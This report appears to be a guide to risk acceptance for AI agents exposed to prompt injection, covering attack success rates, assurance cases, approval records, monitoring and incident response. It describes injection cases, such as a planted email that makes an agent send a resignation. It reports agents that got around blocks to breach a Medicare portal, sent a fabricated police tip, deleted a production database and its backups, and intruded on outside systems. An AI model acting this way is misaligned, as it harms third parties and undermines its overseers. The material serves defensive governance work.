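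The 1.4% rate is a large improvement, since the same attacker succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 with the old safeguards. Whether it is low enough depends on whether a user or the developer is judging. If each user met one attack of this strength a year, a single user could expect a compromise about every 71 years, but 100,000 users together could expect 1,400 a year. A user might reasonably accept that risk, but the developer has to decide whether 1,400 compromises a year are acceptable. Anthropic does not state in its post how many it would tolerate.

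OpenAI released Atlas in October 2025, and users soon published attacks on it. Fortune (2025) reports that one user hid "copy to clipboard" actions in buttons. OpenAI pointed to systems to detect and block attack campaigns, a watch mode for sensitive sites, and a mode where the agent works without the user's logins.

OpenAI trained an automated attacker to look for weaknesses, and by December it had found a new class of attacks. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in the user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the CEO instead. OpenAI retrained the agent and strengthened its safeguards, and presented this cycle of finding and fixing attacks as its main defence. It also recommended that users stay logged out where possible and avoid broad requests, such as asking the agent to review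 all emails and take whatever action is needed.

OpenAI did not treat a reproducible attack as a reason to keep the product off the market. Its approach is defensible when users can recover from the attacks that succeed before the fix. If an agent is tricked into sending a resignation letter, the user is embarrassed but can usually explain it. If it is tricked into sending a large payment to a stranger, the money may be impossible to recover by the time the developer finds the weakness, and the update will protect only later users.

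Public agencies have been more cautious. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk tasks, which would exclude a browser agent logged in to a bank. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that language models suit systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The Decoder likewise finds it hard to justify using agents for banking or confidential documents until someone solves the problem.

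These agencies have reasons to be cautious because they do not share in the revenue from a successful product and would probably be criticized after a disaster. Developers have the opposite incentive, so a well-known company's release of an agent is weak evidence that the agent's rate is acceptable for someone else's use, particularly when the company advises users to limit what the agent can reach.

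### Grading the attacker

Common Criteria, an international scheme, certifies the security of computer products without setting a maximum rate. Its evaluators judge whether a product can resist an attacker with a stated "attack potential" (Ruiz Gualda, 2009, *The public domain*), which is a measure of the skill and resources that an attack requires.

The evaluator considers how long the attack takes, how much expertise and knowledge of the product it needs, what equipment it uses, and how much opportunity the attacker has. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, also counts access to samples of the product. The same factors can describe an attack on the email assistant:

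| Factor | Easier attack | Harder attack |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A few minutes | Several weeks of trial and error |
| Expertise | Copying a published injection | Inventing a new technique |
| Knowledge | The user's email address | The standing instructions, tools and safeguards |
| Samples | No copy of the assistant | A copy to practise on |
| Equipment | An email account | A frontier model that writes attacks |
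| Opportunity | One message | Hundreds of messages that nobody notices |

The right-hand column describes an attack that requires more of the attacker. The assistant has high resistance if only such attacks work, and almost none if a copied injection from an ordinary account works, even if that rarely happens in a mixed set of tests.

A deployer could use this approach to write a requirement such as "a professional with a copy of the assistant, a frontier model and one week must not be able to make it forward confidential mail". This requirement is easier to relate to real attackers than a rate of 0.0027%, and a tester can attempt it without 109,000 trials. It also addresses the sceptics' complaint, because the tester looks for failures as an attacker would.

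A week without a successful attack shows only that one particular professional failed, so the result depends heavily on who the tester was. Because agents behave unpredictably, the requirement also has to specify how many tries an attack gets. An attack that works once in 50 tries is unlikely to work on a single attempt but likely to work at least once in hundreds.

A grade given in spring may also overstate an agent's resistance by autumn, even if nobody has changed the agent. Ruiz Gualda treats public information as a source of knowledge for attackers. A new injection may take an expert three weeks to find, but once she publishes it, anyone can use it in minutes. Better attacking models have a similar effect because they replace human expertise.

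Whether an organisation needs to assess attack potential or attack success rates depends on the attackers it expects. A bank that expects a determined attacker should ask whether anyone with that attacker's resources can cause the harm. A firm that expects thousands of copied attack emails needs a success rate to work out how many will get through. Many organisations face both kinds of attacker and should ask for both results.

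### Limits by severity of harm

Whether a rate justifies deployment depends mainly on the worst harm the agent's permissions allow. A deployer can estimate that harm using several measures AIUC suggests for financial institutions: the largest transaction the agent can make, how fast it can make transactions, how many sensitive records it can reach, and how long staff would need to detect and reverse a mistake. An agent that can make one $50 refund a day belongs in a different row from one that can make a thousand in a minute.

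An agent that could cause several kinds of harm has to pass the test for each. The email assistant might pass the first row because it produces few bad summaries, but fail the third because it can leak the inbox. The percentages below are working figures, not an established standard. They assume 3,650 attacks a year and would change if the agent faced more or fewer.

| Severity of harm | What disqualifies the agent | What is tolerable | Evidence needed |
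|---|---|---|---|
| Minor and easy to reverse, such as a bad draft | More failures than staff can notice and correct | About 1%, if that is below the calculated ceiling | A few hundred varied attempts, including adaptive attacks; a check that staff do catch the mistakes |
| Costly but recoverable, such as a small payment or deleted files with a backup | Expected loss above the agreed budget, or a single event the organisation could not absorb | A rate below the ceiling, often between 0.01% and 0.1% | Thousands of independent adaptive attempts; an estimate of exposure; a successful trial of the refund or backup |
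| Serious and irreversible, such as a leak of confidential mail | Any reproducible attack within reach of a likely attacker | At most 0.003% for one leak per decade, with no known working attack | Over 100,000 clean independent trials or, more realistically, software limits that block the leak; independent testers with the resources of a likely attacker |
| Grave, such as danger to life or the loss of all customer records | Any route to the harm that the permissions leave open, even if no attack has yet succeeded | No attack success rate on its own | Direct checks that software blocks every known route when an engineer bypasses the model; an independent search for other routes |

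## What the written decision should contain

A company that has tested an agent, estimated its exposure and set a ceiling can still lose track of why it approved the agent. A year later the tester may have left, the supplier may have replaced the model, and the file may hold only a test report with a percentage in it. Two older kinds of record address this. Engineers of safety-critical systems write assurance cases, in which they argue step by step from evidence to a claim about the system. US government officials sign authorisations to operate, in which one named person accepts the remaining risk.

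### Arguing from a test to a claim

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) lists the parts of an assurance case in Assurance 2.0, a recent version of the method. A claim asserts something about the system, such as "The train is safe", and smaller claims support it. Evidence establishes facts that bear directly on a claim. Arguments connect the evidence to the claim, and side claims state the assumptions an argument needs. Defeaters are doubts about any of these parts.

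A small office might claim that its email assistant will leak confidential mail no more than once in ten years. It could use a sample of past mail to support the claim that it receives at most 37 attacks a year, and an adaptive test to support the claim that at most 0.27% of them succeed. Multiplying these two limits gives about one leak in ten years. The office would also have to claim that real attackers are no better than the testers were.

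A test report would cover only the success rate. The full case must also include the side claim, so a colleague can object to it.

Objections come in several forms. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts them by what they attack:

- **Rebutting defeaters** are reasons to think that a claim is false. For the email assistant, this could be a message that reliably makes it forward the inbox.
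- **Undermining defeaters** are reasons to distrust the evidence. The automated judge may have missed some leaks, for example.
- **Undercutting defeaters** are reasons why the evidence could be right and the claim still wrong. The supplier may have updated the model after the test.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. This is another undercutting defeater, meaning a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, because an assistant that resists attacks in a test might not resist them in an office.

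Under Assurance 2.0, a claim counts as unsupported until someone has refuted each doubt about it or accepted the doubt as a remaining risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that an open doubt also removes support from every claim above it, up to the top one. If nobody has answered a doubt about how many attacks the office receives, the claim about leaks remains unsupported even after 100,000 clean test attempts.

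Some engineers summarise an assurance case by counting doubts, writing 5|7 when they have resolved five of seven. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that this notation doesn't define how much confidence each resolved doubt adds. A case with nine trivial doubts resolved and one fatal doubt open would score 9|10. The written decision should therefore name the open doubts.

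The people who write the case often want the system approved, and may think only of doubts they can answer. Assurance 2.0 tries to correct for this with counter-cases, which are arguments that the system lacks the claimed property. The office could ask someone outside the project to write a page on how the email assistant will leak mail.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) reports that assurance cases had served traditional safety-critical systems well but were "floundering" with autonomous systems built on machine learning and with applications focused on security. An AI agent deployed where it will be attacked falls into both categories.

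### Accepting the remaining risk by name

An assurance case can be complete before anyone has decided that the doubts it lists are acceptable. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, published in December 2018, makes that decision a separate step. The owner of a system assembles a package with its security and privacy plans, the assessment reports, a plan for fixing known faults and a summary. A senior manager, the authorising official, reads the package, consults colleagues and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The official cannot delegate this acceptance.

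The decision document states the decision, its terms and conditions, an end date or a review frequency, and any events that should prompt a review. If the official refuses approval and the system is already running, all activity stops. The official can withdraw an approval later, for instance if the owner breaks its conditions.

NIST also has a rule that suits agents well, which is that assessors who retest a system after a fix add their new findings without changing the original ones. Suppose attacks on the email assistant succeed 0.7% of the time, the supplier adjusts a filter, and a second test finds no successful attacks. The official needs both results, because the supplier may have tuned the filter to the attacks in the first test.

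An official may approve a system only for a short live trial, with few users and extra logging. This puts fewer people at risk, but an agent with access to a real inbox can still leak real mail during the trial.

A signature can also become routine. A template memo on the website of the IRS, the US tax agency, already contains the statement that the official has found the risk acceptable, with blanks for the names and dates. An official could fill it in without giving a reason. An assurance case supplies the reasons, so the record for an agent should include both an assurance case and a signed acceptance of the risk.

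Most organisations buy agents that someone else has built and tested. For US agencies in this position, NIST describes an "authorization to use", in which the customer relies on the provider's package but its own official accepts the risk to its data. The official considers how old the test results are, whether the customer's environment differs from the tested one, and how sensitive the information is. If the package lacks detail, the customer can ask the provider for more information or stronger protections, or add protections itself.

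The formal procedure requires an existing federal authorisation, which a private firm's supplier may not have. The firm can still follow the same steps using the developer's system card. If the card leaves out the safeguards or combines several settings in one rate, the firm can ask the supplier for the missing details.

### What to enter for an agent

The record starts with the baseline configuration and the permitted use, because every other entry refers to them. It should give a version for each part, including the standing instructions and any tools from other suppliers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The organisation reviews the agent's permissions only at deployment, and other agents gradually come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool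 in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The record for that agent should have listed the minor tool and the other agents that relied on the procurement agent's output.

The next entries describe the assumed attacker, the test design and raw counts, and the exposure estimate with its range. Without a description of the attacker, nobody can tell whether a later incident fell within the risk the official accepted. The record should also state the worst action the agent's listed tools and credentials permit, whatever the test found.

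The threshold needs a reason and a date. The date shows whether the company chose it before or after seeing the results.

The written decision should have a separate field for dissent, in the dissenter's own words. NIST has officials document relevant input from the organisation's senior risk managers as part of the decision, but the engineer who ran the test may know more about the agent's weaknesses than those managers do. If the agent fails later, the entry shows whether someone predicted the failure and why the official disagreed.

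The record ends with the decision, any conditions, a signature and an expiry date. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want organisations to assign responsibility for the agent's errors and to sort its actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. People, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

### A record for the email assistant

The record below is for a 60-person office. Its figures, names and dates are invented, and the test is the hypothetical one described earlier.

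| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Baseline configuration | Model 4.2, reasoning off; harness 1.8; standing instructions version 12; can search and read the whole inbox, and forward and send to any address; mail classifier 3.1; no confirmation step; no memory |
| Permitted use | Daily summaries for 60 staff, with mail from any sender |
| Assumed attacker | An outsider with a purchased copy of the assistant and one week to practise |
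| Test design | 2–6 November 2026; four testers from outside the project; 20 scenarios with 100 adaptive attempts each |
| Raw counts | 14 leaks in 2,000 attempts (0.7%), across 5 scenarios; 9 of the 14 messages worked again when repeated |
| Exposure | 730,000 emails a year; best estimate 37 attacks; upper estimate 730, from a random sample of 3,000 emails with no injections |
| Worst permitted action | Forwards the whole inbox to a stranger; cannot be undone |
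| Threshold and reason | One leak in ten years, and no repeatable attack by the assumed attacker; set on 12 October 2026 because the mail includes clients' medical letters |
| Open doubts | The best estimate of exposure is a judgement; nobody tested attachments |
| Dissent | Head of operations: "The testers knew far more than any real attacker will. We should approve it." |
| Decision | Not approved for any live inbox |
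| Signatory | Managing director, 16 November 2026 |
| Expiry | The refusal stands until a new record replaces it |

The office should expect 0.26 leaks a year at the best estimate of exposure, more than twice the 0.1 it tolerates, and about five a year at the upper estimate.

The head of operations may be right about the testers. If real attackers succeeded only a third as often, the expected number would fall to 0.09 a year, and the assistant would meet the limit at the best estimate but still fail at the upper estimate. The nine repeatable messages also rule it out whatever the rate, because the assumed attacker could find one and send it. The managing director can therefore accept the objection and still refuse to deploy the assistant.

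Suppose the office then removes the send and forward tools and displays the summaries as plain text. This is a new baseline, so it needs a new record. An engineer bypasses the model and calls each removed tool directly, and every call fails. In 1,000 new attempts, attackers produce eight false summaries and no leaks. At this 0.8% success rate, the office should expect between one false summary every three years and about six a year.

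The worst that can still happen is that someone acts on a false summary, for example by paying the wrong account. The managing director approves the new baseline until 26 February 2027, on condition that staff open the original message and check the details through another channel before paying anyone. She is now accepting the risk of a few false summaries, and the software prevents the assistant from sending mail.

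### The ProofAgent Index

A company with hundreds of agents may prefer one score to hundreds of such tables. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, proposes the ProofAgent Index, which combines four scores from 0 to 100. Evaluation (E) covers the agent's behaviour in tests. Context (Q) covers the quality of its instructions, tool descriptions and guardrails. Compliance (C) covers evidence that it follows the applicable rules, and Governance (G) covers ownership, approval, monitoring and the ability to roll it back. With equal weights, the index is their geometric mean:

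index = (E × Q × C × G)^(1/4)

A geometric mean penalises one low score more than an arithmetic mean does, but the penalty is small. Scores of 90, 90, 90 and 40 give 73.5, compared with an arithmetic mean of 77.5. In Bousetouane's experiments, an index of 65 was enough for "ready with caveats" and 85 for "ready", so an agent with these scores would be ready with caveats even if the 40 was for its behaviour under attack. With the other three scores at 90, the fourth could fall to about 25 before the index dropped below 65.

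If an assessor finds a blocking fault, such as a critical safety failure or a tool breach, the index is capped at 64. Missing evidence on a required dimension also blocks release. The accompanying report names the finding that triggered the block and gives the score before the cap, so developers can see whether a blocked agent is improving. These features would be useful in any agent record.

Bousetouane tested the index on 12 configurations, each set in healthcare or finance, with a weak, middling or strong model and either sparse or full instructions and controls. Each configuration's index came from 25 test turns, and whether it passed depended on ten turns with different traps. Four of the 12 passed. The reported AUC is 0.98, meaning that a randomly chosen passing configuration has a 98% chance of having a higher index than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counted as half.

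The published scores do not support the paper's case for combining four dimensions. Every failing configuration scored 52.04 or less on Evaluation and every passing one scored 96 or more, so Evaluation alone separates the two groups perfectly and should have an AUC of 1. The paper reports 0.80. The paper also says the cap raised the AUC from 0.97 to 0.98, but the cap changed no score, because the highest blocked configuration was already at 56.78.

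Two of the eight failing configurations were rated "ready with caveats", with scores of 69.95 and 80.00. Both combined the weak model with full instructions and controls. A buyer who relied on the rating would have deployed this combination, which failed 52% of the time in a larger run of 10,000 adversarial turns.

The same software, using traps from the same source, produced both the index and the outcomes. Bousetouane discloses an affiliation with the companies that develop the software. The paper sorts failures into unsafe behaviour, tool misuse, hallucination and false claims to have used a tool. It gives no separate rate for planted content, so nobody could use the index to estimate how many hostile emails will succeed.

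In the larger run, the middling model failed in 49.8% of turns with sparse instructions and controls and in 0.5% with full ones. Several things changed at once, so it is unclear which of them helped. The difference is still a good reason to record the version of the standing instructions and tool descriptions in the written decision, since a small edit to either could change the agent's behaviour.

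### Law and official guidance

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which will apply to high-risk systems in two stages from December 2027, requires developers to declare a system's accuracy but not its resistance to attack. A deployer who wants an attack success rate should therefore ask for it in the contract.

In the United States, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, led by CAISI. It covers security, identity and how agents work together, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury suggests it may lead to guidance that affects procurement, checks on suppliers and possibly what regulators expect of supervised industries. CAISI issued a request for information on 12 January, according to CADE's *US standards body seeks input on securing AI agent systems*, and later summarised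 the answers. Neither document is a draft standard, so neither gives deployers a template for the written decision.

The most detailed official advice is the joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, which CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May. It is not binding, but the agencies call governance, explicit accountability, monitoring and human oversight "essential prerequisites" and want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

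The agencies also have little confidence in current tests. Many evaluation methods can give different results when the wording changes slightly or the scenario changes, and they only partly capture real conditions. The agencies warn that these gaps can make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. An organisation that follows this advice could not approve an agent on its attack success rate alone. Its written decision would also have to explain how staff can stop the agent and restore an earlier version, and where they keep logs that the agent cannot alter.

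### How much to publish

Buyers need detail to judge an agent, but some of that detail would also help attackers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ask organisations to share their evaluation findings so that others can improve their tests. NIST has organisations mark and protect the sensitive parts of an authorisation package, including known vulnerabilities, and lets a provider and customer agree on the terms for sharing the package.

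The company can avoid much of the conflict between informing buyers and helping attackers by publishing its test results but withholding the text of working attacks, which anyone could copy within minutes. A buyer learns a lot from "14 leaks in 2,000 attempts", but an attacker still doesn't know which message to send. A high published rate might attract attackers to a weak product, but they can already find weak products by trying them, which most buyers can't do.

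A company might divide the contents of its record like this:

| Reader | What to share |
|---|---|
| Public | Model and product version; permissions; test dates; definition of success; raw counts with safeguards on and off; the types of attack that worked |
| Customers, under a confidentiality agreement | Results by scenario; safeguards in detail; known faults without a fix; the plan and dates for fixing them |
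| Supplier, signatory and security staff | Working attacks; full standing instructions; filter settings |

Attackers do worse when they know less, so some companies would rather keep everything secret. Even so, Nasr and colleagues beat the MELON defence in most cases without knowing how it worked. Keeping a safeguard's design secret may delay attackers, but an official shouldn't accept a risk on the assumption that nobody will work out the design.

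It makes more sense to keep test scenarios secret, because developers can train on published ones. Customers can still learn how many scenarios there were and which harms they covered, and an outside assessor can inspect the full set.

A duty to publish could also discourage thorough testing, since a company that looks harder for leaks will find more of them. Customers can reduce this problem by agreeing with the supplier, before the test begins, on who the testers will be, how many attempts they will get and which figures will be published. If the supplier then stops the test early, it has to publish that fact too.

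For the email assistant, the supplier should get the nine repeatable messages immediately, and customers should learn that such messages exist. The office's clients also have an interest, because their medical letters are in the inbox. The office can tell them that software reads their letters, whether it can send mail, and whom to contact if something goes wrong, but they don't need the filter settings.

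## When the decision must be reopened

The managing director approved the restricted email assistant until 26 February 2027. The tests behind her approval become less reliable every month, even if nobody changes the assistant.

Attackers keep inventing new attacks. CAISI's staff raised the success rate against an unchanged model from 11% to 81% by writing new attacks. Dziemian and colleagues argue that security benchmarks go out of date even faster than capability benchmarks, so they plan to hold new competitions every quarter.

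Working attacks also spread from skilled attackers to people who copy them. The company that expects about nine compromises a year faces 3,650 attacks, nearly all of them copies that rarely work. If a tenth of the copiers get hold of an attack that works 20% of the time, the expected number of compromises rises to about 81 a year.

Use also tends to grow. The office expects about six false summaries a year at its upper estimate of exposure. If it extends the assistant from 60 staff to 240 and hostile mail grows in proportion, it should expect about 23. The approval also depends on staff opening the original message before they pay anyone, and after three months of accurate summaries some will probably stop checking.

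### Changes that void the approval

Any change to the baseline configuration or the stated use ends the approval, because the managing director signed for something else. She doesn't have to repeat every test, since some of the evidence usually still applies:

| Change | What to test again | What may be carried over |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or standing instructions | Adaptive attacks and ordinary tasks, in full | The exposure estimate; the list of worst permitted actions; direct checks of software limits, after a quick repeat |
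| New tool | Worst permitted actions, including combinations with the old tools; adaptive attacks aimed at the new tool | The exposure estimate, if the tool brings in no outside content |
| New data source | Exposure through that source; attacks planted in it; the harm if its contents leak | Exposure through the old sources; direct checks of software limits |
| Wider permission | Worst permitted actions; the threshold; attacks that use the permission | The exposure estimate; success rates for harms that the permission does not affect |
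| New user group | Direct attacks by those users; the requests they typically make; exposure | Results for planted content, if their requests resemble the old ones |
| Safeguard removed | Adaptive attacks without it | The exposure estimate; earlier results with that safeguard off, for the same versions |

Rerunning saved attacks is a quick first check on a new model version. If a message that hijacked the old version also hijacks the new one, the office can reject the new version within an hour. If every saved message fails, the office learns much less, because it gave its nine repeatable messages to the supplier, who may have trained the new version on them.

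A wider permission can make an agent much more dangerous without making it easier to hijack. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an agent at PocketOS, a software company, that ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task in May and responded by deleting an entire production database and the backups. According to the chief executive, the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking a user. Nobody had attacked the agent, but an attacker who hijacked one with that permission could have done the same damage.

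A deployer can react only to changes it knows about, so its contract should require the supplier to announce new versions before they go live. The deployer also needs to know about faults discovered in old tests. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a supposedly isolated test environment at the evaluation firm Irregular that could reach the public internet. Irregular later traced its customers' public disclosures to one faulty scenario. The article argues that every evaluation should leave a "receipt" showing which version ran, under what configuration, who approved it and what changed. A deployer can use the receipt to check whether a newly discovered fault affected its own results, and should treat results without a receipt as missing.

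### Counting successes against the live agent

Suppose a company approved an agent on the basis that 0.1% of attacks succeed. In 500 attacks it should expect half a success on average. If the rate is still 0.1% and the attacks are independent, the chance of three or more successes is

P(3 or more) = 1 − P(0) − P(1) − P(2) = 1 − 0.6064 − 0.3035 − 0.0758 = 0.0143

This is less than 2%, so the third success should reopen the decision. The company doesn't have to wait for all 500 attacks before it acts. Using the same 2% limit, it can also set thresholds for smaller and larger counts:

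| Attacks observed | Successes that reopen the decision |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1 |
| 200 | 2 |
| 500 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 4 |
| 2,000 | 6 |

Checking at all five points raises the total chance of a false alarm, but it stays below 9%. The company should choose its checkpoints before launch, because checking the count every day and picking the worst moment would produce more false alarms.

The rule will usually catch a large rise in the rate of successful attacks but miss a small one. If the true rate rises tenfold, from the approved 0.1% to 1%, there is an 88% chance of at least three successes in 500 attacks. If it only doubles, the chance is 8%. Even no successes in 500 attacks wouldn't confirm that the approved rate still holds, because that result is compatible with a rate of 0.6%, six times the approved one.

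Three successes with the same message show that someone has a repeatable attack, which is a good reason to reopen the decision even though the successes are not independent.

A single grave compromise, such as the loss of all customer records, reopens the decision immediately, regardless of how many others have occurred. A single leak of confidential mail also reopens it if the deployer's threshold rules out any repeatable attack, because the leak may be the first sign of one. In both cases, someone should switch the agent off before the review starts.

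The 60-person office can't use the 500-attack rule, because at its best estimate of 37 attacks a year it would need more than 13 years to observe 500. It can count false summaries per year instead. With 37 attacks a year and a success rate of 0.8%, the chance of two or more false summaries in a year is less than 4%. If that happens, the success rate or the number of attacks may be higher than the office assumed, and either would justify a review.

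### How undetected attacks bias the count

The count includes only the attacks that somebody notices, so the measured rate is roughly

measured rate = true rate × share of successes noticed ÷ share of all attacks noticed

The attack success rate the company measures is probably too low, because the company is likely to notice a smaller share of the successful attacks than of the failed ones. A filter mostly flags familiar attacks, which usually fail, while a successful attacker often hides what the agent did. The measured rate would be accurate if the company noticed the same share of both, such as half.

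Suppose an agent's true attack success rate has risen from 0.1% to 1%, and a company logs all 500 attacks but notices only one in five successes. It will notice one success on average instead of five. The chance that it counts at least three is 8%, compared with 88% if it noticed every success, so it will probably leave the agent running.

Reading the agent's logs by hand won't solve this. Most agents show a history of their tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these histories too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

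The company can estimate what share of successful attacks it misses by staging some itself. Suppose an engineer uses the agent's account to send 20 dummy files to an outside address, at different times and in different ways, and the security team notices eight. To estimate the total number of real successes, the team should multiply the number it finds by about 2.5, or by more if real attackers hide their work better than the engineer did.

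An office could also detect leaks by putting a decoy in the inbox, such as a message with a fake password to a system that nobody uses. Any attempt to log in with that password means the contents of the inbox have leaked, even if every summary looked normal.

### How long detection took in 2026

In 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their agents had reached external systems without authorisation, mostly during training or tests. The dates show that such actions can go unnoticed for a long time.

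In June, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by the government agency Services Australia. In July, an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent Philadelphia police a made-up witness tip about an unsolved murder. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the Australian dates, from documents tabled in parliament, and The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* gives the American ones:

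| Incident | Date | Developer found it | Developer told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August (54 days) | 10 September (83 days) |
| Philadelphia tip | 18 July | 28 September (72 days) | 7 October (81 days) |

The figure usually reported for Australia is 84 days. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, the US date when the breach began, to 10 September, the Australian date when the email arrived. Using either country's dates throughout gives 83 days. More importantly, the Australian figure covers the time until notification, while the 72 days reported for Philadelphia cover only the time until detection.

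OpenAI attributed the weeks between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI then emailed a public inbox that Services Australia checked once a day. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later and took the portal offline on 15 September.

Other delays were longer. CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system in January and read someone's personal information. Anthropic disclosed this in September. The victims may not notice an intrusion either. SC Media reports that two of the organisations Anthropic managed to reach about three earlier intrusions had not detected the activity before Anthropic told them.

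None of these incidents were prompt-injection attacks. The agent in Australia got around repeated blocks while looking for statistics. Anthropic had told Haiku never to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. Anthropic blames the intrusions by its models on biased reasoning, in which the model disregarded evidence that it was on the real internet, and on recklessness in pursuing its task. The models had internet access because the tests were misconfigured.

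The incidents therefore don't show how often injections succeed, but they are discouraging evidence about detection, because these developers had the agents' full records and plenty of skilled staff. A deployer has some advantage because it watches one assistant, whereas OpenAI searched through billions of test runs. But an attacker who plants an injection may also try to hide the result, and there is no sign that anyone did so in these incidents.

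### The incident practices of October 2026

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. The agencies write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI" because an executive order now requires the term. For the same reason, CAISI, which helped write the practices, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

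National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) sets out the five phases:

- **Prepare.** Operators limit the agent's access, build ways to stop it quickly, and start only when senior leaders accept the risk.
- **Detect.** They monitor the model, the harness, the host machine and the network, and attack their own monitors to find weaknesses.
- **Respond.** They preserve evidence, shut down the affected agents, pause similar ones and revoke credentials.
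- **Recover.** They rebuild from verified versions and check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.
- **Report.** They tell affected parties and the government, and the public where appropriate.

The voluntary incident practices issued by NIST, NSA and CISA are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. CISA is thinking especially of agents that are not yet deployed and have reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies say the practices may also apply to deployers.

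Under one definition, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's controls. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If an attacker's email makes an assistant leak an inbox, the leak falls outside this definition because the attacker directed it.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticises this exclusion. He also objects that the practices are written for laboratories, although about half of the roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. He says the monitoring practice leaves out the identity layer, meaning the accounts, tokens and access grants a deployed agent uses to act.

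Leaving out agents hijacked by prompt injection is easier to defend than the other omissions, because the hijacking is an attack and ordinary guidance on security incidents already covers attacks. But that guidance may not fit agents well. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop in May warned that conventional monitoring of networks, machines and identities may miss prompt injection. NIST plans to update its main incident guidance, and according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, one part may cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems. Until that guidance is published, deployers whose agents are attacked have to adapt advice that wasn't written for agents.

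The criticism is only partly right about outsiders. Under the practices, laboratories should notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised and share timelines and transcripts with them. But outsiders still lack advice on what to do next, and the Australian case shows that a notification is of little use if nobody monitors the inbox it is sent to.

### What to set up before launch

An expiry date works best when the agent stops on that day unless someone signs the approval again. The office can arrange this by giving the assistant a mail credential that expires on 26 February 2027. A calendar reminder is weaker, because a busy manager can ignore it.

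The office should also schedule regular tests with new attacks. Every three months is reasonable, and is the interval AIUC sets for outside tests of an agent's tool calls. The testers should write the attacks with the best attacking model they can get. If a new technique becomes public between rounds, they should try it that week.

A staged release limits the damage from a bad decision, but it produces little evidence about rare attacks. If five of the 60 staff try the assistant for a month, they should expect zero to five attacks in total. A month without trouble would therefore be a poor reason to extend the assistant to everyone, though the trial would show whether the summaries are useful and whether staff open the original messages. Each stage needs its own tests and a limit on how many people can use the assistant until the next stage is signed off.

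Bounties encourage people to keep looking for attacks between scheduled tests. The sponsor should pay for attacks that work repeatedly against the deployed version, and let participants practise on a copy with invented data. A valid report reopens the decision just as a real attack would. A lack of reports is weak evidence that the agent is secure, especially if an attacker could earn more by using an attack than by reporting it.

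Logs must be protected from tampering by the agent and kept long enough to investigate an incident discovered late. National Law Review lists tamper-resistant, time-stamped records from which investigators can reconstruct what the agent did. TechRadar recommends relying on logs from the systems the agent acts on, such as the mail server, and checking the agent's own account rather than trusting it. It also notes that companies typically keep logs for 90 days. Under that limit, Services Australia would have had about a week to save its records after OpenAI's email, and the January intrusion would have been long past the limit. Keeping logs for a year would have covered every delay described here. Logs of private mail are sensitive, however, so the office should restrict who can read them.

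Staff also need to practise cutting the agent off. Closing the program is not enough, because the agent's tokens (digital keys that let it into other systems) may stay valid. Workshop participants also warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can reach several services. Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to list every account and key an AI system uses, and to decide in advance what they can isolate without disrupting their other work.

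A rehearsal for the email assistant could take half an hour. An administrator revokes the token at the mail server, times how long that takes, and confirms that the assistant can no longer open the inbox. She then looks for anything that would keep working without the token, such as a forwarding rule or a second connected app. Someone else should repeat the exercise while she is on holiday, because an attack could happen in her absence.

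After a real compromise, the office should fix the weakness, replay the attack, and try variations on it before restoring the agent's access. The variations are needed because a failed replay shows only that the original message no longer works. Restarting the agent also requires a new record in which the managing director signs to accept the remaining risk.
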